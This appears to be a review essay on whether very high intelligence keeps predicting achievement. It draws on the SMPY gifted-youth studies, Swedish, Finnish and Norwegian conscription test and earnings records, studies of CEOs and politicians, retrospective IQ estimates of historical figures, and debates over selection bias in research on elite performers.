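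Kell and colleagues plotted each participant's childhood scores on a chart, with mathematics along the bottom and verbal reasoning up the side, and averaged the positions of people with similar careers. Those with degrees, jobs or creative work in the arts and humanities clustered towards the upper left, where verbal scores are high relative to mathematics scores. Those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics clustered towards the lower right, and lawyers fell in between. The Duke group showed the same pattern. Even the SAT was too easy to show the pattern's full extent. The 21 people who later took advanced degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 out of 800 in mathematics before they were 13, so some of them probably had ability that the test could not measure.

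This was as much a matter of choice as of ability. For 94 per cent of the 320, the weaker of the two scores was also in the top 1 per cent, so nearly all of them could have coped with most professions, but they still tended to choose fields that used their greatest strength.

Spatial ability, the skill of picturing and mentally moving shapes, helps to predict the kind of creative work gifted children later do, beyond what SAT scores predict. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants who took spatial tests as well as the SAT in the late 1970s. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Their SAT scores accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in which of four kinds of creative work they had done, and adding the spatial scores raised this to 18 per cent. Patent holders tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, while people who published in the humanities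 and social sciences tended to be stronger in verbal ability. Most of the variation remains unexplained, which is unsurprising over 35 years. The childhood interests of SMPY participants also helped to predict their fields, even after accounting for their abilities.

Talent searches that test only mathematical and verbal ability miss about half of the children in the top 1 per cent for spatial ability. These studies would therefore count some able people who became engineers or inventors as not gifted, which makes the gap between the gifted groups and everyone else look a little smaller than it is.

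### Family background, schooling and credentials

Strenze found that parents' social position predicts education almost exactly as well as test scores do. This is a problem for any comparison of gifted children with the national average, because a child of two professionals would have more than a 2 per cent chance of a doctorate whatever the child's ability. Talent searches also depend on adults who know about them. Critics in a Nature (2016) feature on SMPY worry that the tests miss children, especially in poor and rural districts.

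Family background is less of a problem when comparing the top and bottom quarters of SMPY, since everyone in them came through the same talent searches. But the comparison does not adjust for parents' income or education, which could explain part of the difference if richer or better-educated parents were more common in the top quarter.

Special schooling is harder to separate from ability. Many able children skip grades, start college early or take advanced courses. Stewart-Williams's web page *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* quotes a passage reporting that 95 per cent of participants in one study did something of this kind. Lubinski and Benbow cite two 25-year studies in which people who had moved ahead faster at school later published more in science than equally able people who had not. They take this as evidence that acceleration works. If they are right, some of the achievement they credit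 to early ability is due to the schooling that ability made possible. However, children were not assigned to these programmes at random, so unusually keen children may have been more likely to enter them.

Being labelled gifted may itself also have an effect. In 1974, the British psychologist Joan Freeman began a study that compared children whom adults had labelled gifted with unlabelled children of the same ability and with children taken at random. The labelled children had more emotional problems than either other group. By the time the gifted participants were in their mid-forties, their excellent school results had not reliably led to outstanding success. Across the whole sample, though, people with higher intelligence were more likely to be successful.

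Selection by test score, one of Strenze's explanations, may also help explain why high-scoring children earn more degrees. Degrees also depend on opportunity. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) notes that 27 per cent of the men in Terman's study earned doctorates, but only 4 per cent of the women. In the first two SMPY groups, half a century later, the figures were 28 per cent for men and 24 per cent for women. The women in Terman's study had qualified by the same standard as the men, and their more limited opportunities explain most of the difference.

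The link between ability and achievement is not limited to credentials. Patents, publications and incomes also rise with ability, and patents are not awarded for test scores. Lubinski and Benbow cite work in which ability differences within the top 1 per cent still predicted achievement among people with the same level of degree from universities of similar standing. This is the best answer to the objection about credentials, but these outcomes are not equally important, since one patent may change an industry and another may never be used.

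### Why so few became famous

The lists of achievements for the 320 and the 259 include nothing that obviously changed the world. One of the 1,650 won a MacArthur fellowship, a large American award for exceptional creativity. If extreme ability is very valuable, we might expect more from people at these levels.

The groups are small, however, and world-changing achievement is extremely rare. Most of the 320 were born in the late 1960s, when about 3.6 million babies were born in the United States each year, so the group is about as large as the top 1 in 10,000 of a single year's births. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.4, there is only about a 9 per cent chance that any of the 320 would be a one-in-a-million achiever. That is nearly 300 times the chance for 320 people picked at random, but the most likely number is still zero. The group's lack of world-famous members is therefore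 what we should expect with or without a plateau.

Determined people with somewhat less ability may do just as well. In the 2006 study, Lubinski, Benbow and their colleagues compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13 with 586 students on leading American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties the two groups were about equally successful, although one had been identified by a single childhood exam and the other chosen by universities after years of watching them work. But the graduate students had not needed such rare scores to be admitted, and they had already committed themselves to a field.

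Many of the gifted did not make professional distinction their main aim. When researchers asked the 1,650 what made their lives worth living, at least 60 per cent of each sex mentioned family and no more than 20 per cent mentioned work. Thirty per cent of the women and 7 per cent of the men said they would be unwilling to work 40 or more hours a week in their ideal job. Lubinski and Benbow point out that very able children often do not want the careers their parents and teachers expect of them.

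More recent work follows people to about age 50. Lubinski and Benbow describe a 2019 study in which 12 per cent of 677 gifted children and 20 per cent of 605 students from elite science and engineering programmes had become eminent in their careers by then. A 2020 study of 714 such students found that those who became leaders in their fields had, as graduate students, been more interested in science, more willing to give their time to it, and less interested in other subjects. The *‘SMPY’ directory*, an online list of the project's papers, includes a 2023 appeal for support for a follow-up at age 65. The participants from the early 1970s are now in their sixties, so a follow-up at that age could cover their achievements over nearly their whole careers.

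## Top earners, chief executives and politicians in Nordic military test records

For several decades Sweden, Finland and Norway called up most young men for military service and gave them an ability test. Government registers later recorded the same men's earnings and occupations. By linking the two, researchers can find the highest earners in a whole country and see how they scored at about 18 or 19, before their careers began, without relying on people to report their own scores or incomes. The sociologist Marc Keuschnigg pointed out in a statement from Linköping University (2023) that surveys typically miss the highest incomes, whereas the registers hold full income data on all citizens.

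### How the armies tested their conscripts

The Swedish examination took two days. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, a 2026 paper that uses the records, likens the cognitive part to the US military's Armed Forces Qualification Test. A psychologist also interviewed each man for about half an hour and scored his non-cognitive ability separately. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer explain in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018) that interviewers gave higher marks for being outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility, but not for a strong wish to serve in the army.

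Finland tested men in the first weeks of their service, so those who chose civilian service or had a medical exemption have no score, as Terviö (2023) notes in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*. Finland used a questionnaire with 218 yes-or-no questions instead of the interview. Norway's compulsory conscription testing covered the large majority of men, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*.

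| | Sweden | Finland | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive test | Reasoning, synonyms, metal folding, technical comprehension | Visual patterns, verbal, arithmetic | Figures, word similarities, arithmetic |
| When men took it | Before service, at 18 or 19 | First weeks of service | Conscription testing, at about 18 or 19 |
| Share of men with a score | About 94% in the years used for the earnings study | About 80% | The large majority |

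All three armies converted the results into stanines, which put the most able men in a single group, although the Finnish records also include scores on each part of the test. Almost no women appear in any of the records, and some conscripts probably made little effort.

### A plateau among Swedish earners

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) used the Swedish records to find out how able the best-paid men are. They expected ability to level off near the top of the pay scale because well-off families can help their children into the best-paid jobs and one lucky break early in a career tends to bring others.

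The blog post *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) quotes the researchers' account of their sample. Of the 670,203 men who entered the Swedish labour market between 1991 and 2003, they kept 59,387. These men were born in Sweden, had taken the test in a year when at least 90 per cent of the cohort enlisted, and could be followed for 11 years of working life centred on the age of 40.

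Ability rose strongly with pay over most of the wage scale, but levelled off above about €60,000 a year at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, or IQ 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although, according to Linköping University, they earned twice as much as those in the top 2 to 3 per cent. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker plateau. Among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament, differences in prestige were unrelated to ability. The prestige scale ranks occupations, so a leading lawyer and an ordinary one get the same score.

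The average IQ of 115 among top earners is close to the normal model's prediction of about 116 for the top 1 per cent when ability and income correlate at 0.4. But the model cannot explain why men at the 90th percentile of earnings scored as high as men at the 99th. The Swedish curve also flattens when the axis shows percentiles, so the choice of axis is not the cause. Terviö describes the share of Swedish men with the top stanine as level from the 90th percentile and falling steeply after the 97th.

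Chance probably did not cause the plateau, even though the top 1 per cent of the sample is only 594 men. If those men varied as much in ability as the whole sample did, the margin of error on their average would be about 0.08 SD. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.4, average ability should rise by about 0.55 SD between the 90th percentile and the top 1 per cent, about seven times that margin. The slight dip at the very top could more easily be due to chance.

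Oikofuge quotes the researchers as finding no evidence that, in terms of cognitive ability, people with extraordinary wages are more deserving than people who earn half as much. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where Thijs Bol works, cautioned that the study does not show whether top earners stand out in other abilities, or whether the pattern holds in other countries or across the whole workforce.

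### No plateau in Finland or Norway

Marko Terviö, an economist at Aalto University, looked for the same plateau in Finnish records and circulated a first draft within a month. He studied men born between 1962 and 1974 and averaged their earnings from age 35 to 45, as the Swedish study had done. Below the top tenth of earners, the results for the two countries were very similar. In both, the average stanine stayed close to 5 in the lower half of earners and began to climb at around the 40th percentile.

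In Finland, though, test scores rose more steeply with earnings near the top. Among the top 1 per cent of earners, 29 per cent had the highest stanine, which only about 4 per cent of men would get if the scale worked as designed. Scores on the personality questionnaire rose in much the same way. Statistics Finland replaces each wage in the top 1 per cent with that group's median, which blurs the ranking of the best-paid men. But this would tend to hide a rise in ability at the top, so it cannot have produced one.

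Terviö then worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg on a comparison with Norway, using more than 350,000 men in each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* reproduces their abstract. In both countries the top 1 per cent of earners scored about 1 SD higher than men with median earnings, who in turn scored about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1 per cent. Scores rose most steeply with earnings at the top, where the lowest scores were almost absent.

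They called the paper *Steeper at the Top*, which might suggest that returns to ability increase, but on a percentile axis steady returns look steeper there too. Terviö's draft gives the average test-score percentile of Finnish men at three levels of earnings, and the normal model with a correlation of 0.43 nearly reproduces them:

| Level of earnings | Average test-score percentile, Finland | Normal model |
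|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 61 |
| 90th percentile | 68 | 66 |
| Top 1 per cent | 80 | 80 |

The Finnish figures fit steady returns in the upper part of the scale. They fit less well lower down, where the model predicts that the bottom 1 per cent is as far below the median earner as the top 1 per cent is above him. Terviö suspects that some able men have almost no recorded earnings because they were ill or had moved abroad without telling the authorities.

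The spread of scores also departs from the model, which gives the same spread at every earnings level. Terviö measured the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of ability within each earnings group. It was about 1.5 SD in the lower half of the earnings scale and 0.9 SD at the top. Low scorers rarely reach the top of the Finnish earnings scale, although a test that was too easy for the most able men could account for some of the narrowing.

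### Why Sweden might look different

Terviö could only speculate about the reason for the disagreement. The coarseness of the stanine scale seems an unlikely explanation, because the Finnish curve was already steep with stanines and its shape hardly changed when he replaced them with a nearly continuous score. Norway's army uses stanines too. Finnish stanines also drifted upwards because the army kept the same boundaries while scores rose. The average reached 5.87 before the army reset the scale in the mid-1990s, and Terviö used only cohorts from before the reset.

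The Swedish plateau might also have arisen because men who would later earn a great deal took the test less seriously than others, so their scores understated their ability. Terviö considered this plausible because Swedes took the test before service and Finns took it during service. However, Norway also tested most young men as part of conscription, and its data show no plateau.

Men without scores cannot explain the result either. About 15 per cent of the highest Finnish earners have none. The rise in ability between the 90th percentile and the top 1 per cent of earners would disappear only if these men scored, on average, about four standard deviations lower than the top earners who served.

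The blog post *IQ & Income* suggests that the studies covered men at different stages of their careers. Its author enlarged the Swedish charts for men 2, 10 and 20 years into their working lives. After 10 years, average ability was roughly flat across the top four percentiles. After 20 years, it still rose beyond the 90th percentile, though more slowly. The author infers that very high ability pays off late, and that the Finnish and Norwegian men were further on in their careers. But the main Swedish result covers ages 35 to 45, as in Finland, and when Terviö shortened his window to ages 35 to 40, the curve barely changed. Career stage is therefore a weak explanation for the difference between countries, although the 20-year chart suggests that the Swedish plateau is less complete than the main result shows.

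The Swedish sample may also be unusual because it includes only about one in eleven of the men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003. A man born in 1962 who took a steady job at 20 would have started too early to count, while a classmate who started work at 30 after a doctorate would qualify. If the researchers applied the rule this way, men with long educations would be over-represented, and high earners in the sample would differ less in ability than high earners in the country. Terviö found that keeping only men with a complete run of earnings made little difference in Finland, but he did not restrict when they started work.

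Each study's definition of earnings could matter most at the top, where people have more choice over the form their income takes. The Swedish researchers ranked men by wages. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) linked the test scores of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975 to their tax records for 2005 to 2007. Men who scored one SD higher had about 20 per cent more labour earnings. Among men with any capital income, those who scored one SD higher had about 75 per cent more of it. (The researchers estimated 0.56 on a logarithmic scale and rounded this to 60 per cent.) Dividends and capital gains accounted for more of this difference than bank interest did.

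If the most able Swedish owners and managers take much of their income as dividends, a ranking by wages places them too low, which lowers the average ability of the men at the top. Terviö points out that Finnish tax law also encourages people to turn business income into capital income, yet Finland has no plateau. Leaving out entrepreneurial income made little difference to his results. Dividends can therefore explain the Swedish plateau only if taking income this way is more common among able top earners in Sweden than in Finland. Ranking the Swedish men by total income would test this.

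The economies may differ, but Terviö could not think of a mechanism that would flatten the curve in one country and leave it steep in the other. Keuschnigg and his co-authors attributed the flattening to family advantages and luck, but these presumably matter in Finland and Norway too. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) have released replication material for the joint paper in *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*. Keuschnigg and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply.

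On present evidence, the Finnish and Norwegian result deserves more weight, because the samples are about six times as large as the Swedish one and the results from the two countries match closely. The Swedish finding remains unexplained, though, and may reflect something real about how Swedish employers pay people.

### Chief executives

The same Swedish tests show how able Sweden's business leaders were at 18. Adams and colleagues had scores for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom 26,000 ran a company of some size as chief executive between 2004 and 2010. They compared these men with the population and with more than 6,000 lawyers, 9,000 physicians, 40,000 engineers and 9,000 finance professionals with college degrees. The comparison covered three traits that other researchers had found to predict earnings: cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height.

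The median chief executive of a large company, defined as one with total assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), was in the top 17 per cent of the population for cognitive ability. That corresponds to a stanine of 7, which covers IQs from about 111 to 119. Fewer than one in five of these chief executives were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability, yet their median income was in the top 0.1 per cent of the country.

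Under the normal model, a correlation of about 0.3 between cognitive ability and income would produce this combination of moderately high ability and very high pay, even if more ability never stopped helping.

Non-cognitive ability was the best predictor of who became a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. It also best distinguished chief executives from members of other highly skilled professions. Cognitive ability mattered more in large companies, which are more likely to recruit from outside. Adams and her co-authors combined the three traits, weighting each by how strongly it predicted an appointment, and found that the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5 per cent on this combined measure.

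Large-company chief executives scored roughly level with physicians, lawyers, engineers and finance professionals, or above them, even after adjusting for pay. Chief executives of smaller firms and family firms scored lower, especially members of the founding family other than the founder. The researchers suggest that family firms choose from a small pool of relatives, or that an heir's connections and early experience of the business make up for lower scores. Founders scored 0.1 to 0.2 SD below chief executives of non-family companies, although many had built successful businesses.

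The abstract describes the traits as apparently necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. They are certainly not sufficient, since more than 100 times as many men in managerial jobs had better combinations of traits than the median large-company chief executive but did not run a large company during the seven years of the study. The claim that they are necessary is harder to defend, because half of the large-company chief executives fell below that median and most were outside the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability.

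What the labour market normally pays for the three traits accounts for only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives receive. Among chief executives, pay and company size rose with the traits in close to a straight line, but the link was weak, so two chief executives with the same scores could have very different pay. The near-straight line is evidence against a general Swedish plateau, but it is not a direct test of the earlier finding, because it concerns three traits and only people who already run companies.

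### Finance professionals

Finance professionals in the same data earned more on average than lawyers, physicians or engineers, but their traits were not particularly strong. The three traits explained less of their extra pay than that of any of those professions or of chief executives of small firms.

Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, asked whether pay in finance had risen so steeply over several decades because the industry had come to need more skill than others and had begun to attract better people. Using Swedish ability scores and additional data from the United States, they found no evidence that talent in finance had improved, either on average or at the top. Changes in what the market paid for talent could not explain the growing wage premium either.

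They conclude that finance workers receive rising rents, economists' term for pay above what is needed to keep people in the job. Pay in an industry can therefore rise a lot without its staff becoming more able, so estimating their ability from their pay over several decades would show an improvement that had not occurred.

### Politicians

Economists have reasons to expect democracies to elect politicians of rather low ability. Able people usually have better-paid alternatives, so they give up more by entering politics, and they can leave the work to others and still benefit from good government. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, tested this with records of more than 200,000 candidates in Swedish national and municipal elections between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom were elected at some point. The researchers had army assessments of cognitive ability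 and leadership potential for men born between 1951 and 1980. They also estimated the earning potential of everyone in the population from characteristics such as education and occupation.

The politicians scored higher than the people they represented on every measure of ability. Their scores rose with level of office, from unsuccessful council candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament were about as highly selected as people in elite occupations in business and public service. Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more powerful than an ordinary member of parliament, so the ranking by ability does not quite match influence.

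Family privilege does not explain this result. The politicians scored higher than their siblings, and their parents' earnings and social class closely matched those of the whole population. Politicians from poorer families exceeded the average for their background by more than politicians from richer families did.

Parties seem to have done much of the selecting, since Swedes vote mainly for party lists and parties tended to promote their more able members, whatever their class. The system may also encourage able people to stand, because most councillors keep their ordinary jobs and campaigning costs them almost nothing. Countries where candidates must raise large sums or give up a career might get different results.

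Even so, Sweden's parliament can hold only a tiny part of the country's most able people. If the scale worked as designed, about 52,000 of the 1.3 million men in the chief executive study would have scored in the top stanine. If those men held all 349 seats, more than 99 per cent of them would be outside parliament.

### From the ability of the successful to the payoff from ability

Keuschnigg and his co-authors looked at the ability of men at each level of earnings. This comparison is relevant to whether high pay reflects exceptional talent. Measuring how much ability improves a person's chances of high pay requires looking at the earnings of people at each level of ability.

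Only 17 per cent of the men running large companies were in the top 4 per cent for cognitive ability, but this means that men in that group were about five times as likely as other men to run a large company.

*IQ & Income* argues that if an IQ above 115 greatly improved earnings, the average IQ of high earners would be well above 115. It need not be, because the normal model, which assumes steady returns to IQ, also gives an average of only about 116.

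Even a perfectly flat curve would leave extreme ability with a large advantage. Suppose that ability helps men to reach the top tenth of earners exactly as the normal model describes, with the correlation of 0.43 that fits the Finnish figures. Suppose also that ability makes no difference within that tenth, so that everyone in it has the same one-in-ten chance of being in the top 1 per cent. The table compares this plateau with steady returns:

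| Chance of reaching | Man of IQ 100 | Man of IQ 130 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent | 7.8% | 32% | 4 |
| Top 1 per cent, steady returns | 0.5% | 5.2% | 10 |
| Top 1 per cent, plateau | 0.8% | 3.2% | 4 |

The plateau cuts the advantage of a man with an IQ of 130 from about tenfold to fourfold. In the Swedish data, the loss may be somewhat greater for the very highest scorers, since the share of men in the top stanine fell above the 97th percentile. The plateau does not show that intelligence above IQ 115 has no value.

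Studies that group people by ability find no such levelling off. Terviö divided Finnish conscripts into a hundred groups by test score and found that average earnings rose almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly faster above that. Men in the top 1 per cent for ability spent 11 per cent of the years between ages 35 and 45 among the top 1 per cent of all Finnish wage earners. High ability greatly improved their chances of reaching that group, but in any given year most of them were outside it.

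The review *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* describes a study of Swedish conscripts in which earnings rose most steeply with ability among the lowest scorers and at similar, lower rates in all the other groups, including the highest scorers. The study measured ability on the nine-point stanine scale, which is too coarse to show whether men with an IQ of 160 earn more than men with an IQ of 130.

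Neither direction of analysis proves that ability caused the earnings, but comparing brothers removes some of the influence of family. When Bastani and colleagues did this, the extra labour earnings associated with one SD of ability fell by about a fifth, and the extra capital income fell by about two-fifths. This suggests that family background matters more for wealth than for wages.

Among men with the same education and the same kind of occupation, one SD more ability went with only about 3 per cent higher labour earnings, compared with 20 per cent among men in general. Most of the wage gain therefore comes from getting into better-paid work.

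## Studies that start from eminent adults

Some studies start with people who are already eminent and work backwards to estimate their ability. Researchers reconstruct IQs from biographies for figures such as Darwin and Beethoven, who never took an ability test. They also test living eminent people, or use the college a person attended as a rough guide to ability. Unlike the Nordic registers, which hold army test scores from age 18, these studies usually have no scores for people who did not become eminent.

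### Estimating the IQs of the dead

One volume in Terman's series on gifted children started with successful adults and looked back at their youth instead of following children forward, as Simonton (2020) explains in *Galton, Terman, Cox*. In that volume, *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses*, Terman's doctoral student Catharine Cox (1926) tried to estimate the youthful IQs of 301 creators and leaders born between 1450 and 1850. She and her assistants read more than 3,000 biographies. According to Multiple Intelligences Oasis' *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences* (2020), they used primary sources in several languages, computed reliability scores and made estimates for a comparison group too.

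At the time, IQ was a ratio. Terman's test gave each child a mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well. IQ was the mental age divided by the child's real age, times 100, so a five-year-old who performed like an average eight-year-old scored 160. Cox's team applied the same reasoning to evidence about each person's childhood from biographers and early writings.

This method tends to produce estimates of intelligence that are too high. Biographers of a great composer look for signs of early brilliance, but anyone rarely records when an obscure clerk learned to read. The method also counts the effects of teaching as intelligence. John Stuart Mill began Greek at three because his father taught him, so an IQ ratio based on that feat would reflect his father's teaching as well as his own ability.

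The method also makes people hard to compare, because two children of equal ability would get different estimates if one had a devoted biographer and the other left only a baptism record. Cox's ratings of character show how much judgement such work involves. She had raters score 100 of the 301 on 67 traits, and the correlation between two raters' scores ranged from .13 to .83 and averaged .53. At that average, a person whom one rater placed 2 SDs above the mean would, on average, be placed only about 1 SD above it by the other. These figures are for the traits, not the IQs. The raters found the group especially strong in persistence, strength of character and mental power, which are also qualities that biographers like to find in great people.

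Simonton and Song (2009), in *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health, and achievement domain*, re-examined 282 of Cox's figures and found that the more eminent ones had higher estimated IQs, even though restriction of range should weaken any such link in a group where everyone is famous. But part of the relationship could come from the records, because more famous people have longer biographies, which contain more childhood feats for a rater to count.

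Simonton has also estimated the intelligence of US presidents and compared the estimates with ratings of their greatness. A similar difficulty arises because a president's reputation may influence both the estimate and the rating.

### Testing the living, and using colleges instead

The psychologist Anne Roe tested eminent scientists directly, rather than estimating their scores, for a book she published in 1953. But universities had already selected such people through years of examinations, so we should expect even the lowest scorers in a group like this to be well above average, whether or not further ability makes anyone a better scientist.

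Billionaires and senators seldom agree to take ability tests, so Jonathan Wai, one of the researchers who followed the SMPY participants, has instead looked at how many American billionaires, senators, judges and Fortune 500 chief executives went to the most selective colleges. These colleges admit many students with very high test scores, so attendance is some evidence of ability, but it is a weak proxy. An individual student's score can be far from the college's average, and some students get in partly because they are good at sport or their parents went there. Many equally able students study elsewhere because of cost or distance. The college's name and the people students meet there may also help graduates succeed, in which case some of the success that seems to come from ability comes from having attended.

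Even accurate IQ scores for every member of an elite would mean little without knowing how common such scores are in the whole population. Nine per cent of all people have IQs above 120. If 80 per cent of eminent scientists did, people above 120 would be about 40 times as likely to become eminent scientists as people below it. This still would not show whether someone with an IQ of 150 is more likely to become eminent than someone with an IQ of 130.

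### Outstanding children and outstanding adults

The most discussed recent work on people at the top is *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science* that concerns early performance and practice more than intelligence. It combines 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who had performed at the top international level, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers, and examines whether outstanding children and outstanding adults are mostly the same people.

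They concluded that top young performers and top adult performers are almost entirely different people. 82 per cent of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors, and 72 per cent of international seniors had not competed internationally as juniors. Of the chess players who reached the world top ten as under-14s or as adults, nearly 90 per cent did so at only one of the two stages.

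The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers calculated them. They divided the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. If the early group is the top 1 per cent and the later group is the top 5 per cent, the result cannot exceed 20 per cent even if every member of the early group succeeds. The table compares some of the reported overlaps with the lowest and highest values we might expect given the sizes of the groups.

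| Early group | Later group | Reported overlap | If the two were unrelated | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% on ability tests at age 12 | Top 5% of earners, mid-thirties | 1% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Graduates of elite British schools (about 1%) | Top 5% of earners, age 42 | 8% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Graduates of elite US universities (about 5%) | Top 5% of earners, late twenties | 15% | 2.6% | 100% |
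| Top 6.7% at British secondary schools | Graduates of elite British universities (about 5%) | about 10% | 3% | 75% |

Only the top row measures intelligence. Its figure is weak evidence that exceptional ability at 12 has almost no connection with high pay, because it joins 2,329 SMPY participants to a separate set of 3.9 million people and uses salaries in the mid-thirties. By about 50, SMPY participants were earning far more than other Americans. The measure is also too insensitive to show a modest correlation clearly. Under the normal model, Strenze's best correlation for income, .23, would produce an overlap of only 2.5 per cent, so the result would be "97.5 per cent different" instead of "99 per cent different".

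An overlap that sounds small can indicate a strong relationship. If two groups are the same size and about 11 per cent of their combined members belong to both, about a fifth of each group is in the other. If the groups are the top 1 per cent on two jointly normal measures, that overlap requires a correlation of about 0.6.

Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that early success improves a person's chances. In countries that count their athletes, those who reached international junior championships had 49 times the odds of other young athletes of reaching the senior ones. Most senior internationals still came from outside the junior elite, because less than 1 per cent of young athletes belonged to it.

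### Slow starts among the very best

More surprisingly, the review claims that among people at the highest levels, those who went furthest had started more slowly. The 508 world-class athletes studied by Güllich and colleagues had performed worse in their early teens than the 420 who reached only national class. The work of 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had at first ranked lower in citations than that of 1,595 nominees who did not win. Chess players who reached the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those who reached fourth to tenth place, but their ratings at age 14 had been 62 points lower.

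The best adults had also spread their efforts more widely. World-class athletes had on average played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence, and had begun their main sport later than national-class athletes. Nobel laureates had more experience of other sciences, other professions and the arts than winners of national awards. In a study of 911 operas by 59 composers, an opera tended to be more successful if its composer had written more works across all genres, but less successful if the composer had written more in the same genre. Among junior athletes, by contrast, the best had specialised early.

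Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations as hypotheses for further study. People who try several fields may be more likely to find the one that suits them best. Varied practice may make them better learners, because it exposes them to more kinds of problems and teaching methods. They may also be less likely to get injured, burn out or get stuck in something they no longer enjoy.

### Whether selection produces the pattern

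Critics argued that the slow starts could result from how the studies chose their subjects. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the researchers were "conditioning on a collider", which means choosing a sample by something that both traits under study help cause. It added the joke that short players seem to do well in the NBA. A short man has to be extraordinarily skilful to get in, just as people in Lewis's imaginary world who were weak in one trait had to be strong in the other to join the elite.

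Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the link. Alex Dimakis makes the same objection in a passage quoted in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of statistical fallacies*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Dimakis also complains that the review mentions the large advantage of early performers only late in the text.

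Güllich and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism in their review, saying that restriction of range and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again) cannot account for a negative link between early and peak performance. Under the normal model, they are right about restriction of range, which weakens a positive correlation but does not turn it negative.

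The result is different if early performance also helps people get into the sample. If early and adult performance correlate at 0.5 in the population, and the sample is the 1 per cent of people with the highest sum of the two scores, the correlation inside the sample is about −0.55.

Nobel nominations may involve this kind of selection. Scientists nominate colleagues whose work they know, and early fame helps make work known. A nominee who started slowly has probably done something remarkable since, and remarkable work also wins the prize. This selection is less obvious among the athletes, whom the researchers classified by their senior results. It could still operate if early success brings coaching and funding that keep moderately talented athletes in the sport until they reach national class.

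The chess comparison is weak because it has only 15 players in one group and 9 in the other. If their ratings at age 14 had a standard deviation of 100 points, chance alone would produce a gap of 62 points or more between the groups, in either direction, about one time in seven.

The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* tests the selection argument with simulations and with records that follow chess players and athletes over time. Selection alone could make a useful early trait look useless or harmful among world-class adults. The size of the distortion depended on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite. These results remove the main reason for thinking that selection could not have produced all of the results in the *Science* review, but they do not prove that it did.

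After an anonymous commenter objected, Gelman ended his blog post by accepting the descriptive findings as they stand and conceding that it was unfair to slam the paper for presenting them. He remained sceptical of the claim that similar patterns in different fields point to universal principles of development. That seems fair, since similar selection in every field would also produce similar patterns.

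Studies that follow the same people through their careers are less open to this objection. The review cites a study of more than 26,000 scientists, film directors and artists, in which runs of unusually successful work tended to follow several years of trying different subjects or styles. Because the study compares periods within the same careers, differences in talent between people cannot explain the pattern. But it covers only people with careers of at least ten years, so it leaves out those who experimented and gave up sooner.

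The distinction matters most for the review's advice that elite programmes should stop choosing the top young performers. Güllich and colleagues recommend choosing children who are above average but not at the top, and who practise seriously in more than one discipline. About 18 per cent of international juniors go on to compete internationally as seniors. If the odds for other young athletes are 49 times lower, only about 0.4 per cent of them do. To be a better choice than the junior internationals, the recommended children would need a success rate above 18 per cent. Comparisons between world-class and national-class adults cannot provide the recommended children's success rate, because they leave out the children with the same broad training who reached neither level.

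## Tests of an IQ threshold for creativity and job performance

Psychologists who study creativity test whether extra intelligence stops helping by giving the same people an intelligence test and a creativity test, then looking for an IQ above which creativity scores stop rising. The threshold they usually propose is 120.

### From Guilford to Gladwell

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford studied divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. A typical task is to list as many uses as possible for a shoe in two minutes. In the 1960s Guilford proposed that a high IQ is almost necessary for a high score on such tests but does not guarantee one. People with low IQs would then all score low, while people with high IQs could score anywhere from low to high, so a chart of creativity against IQ would show a triangle of dots.

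Other researchers turned this triangular pattern into the threshold hypothesis, which instead predicts that intelligence and creativity correlate positively below a certain IQ and not at all above it. People often credit the hypothesis to Guilford and to E. Paul Torrance, whose creativity tests several later studies used. But a triangular scatterplot does not imply a threshold. If the creativity scores of people at any given IQ are spread evenly between zero and a ceiling that rises steadily with IQ, their average is half the ceiling, so it also rises steadily at every IQ.

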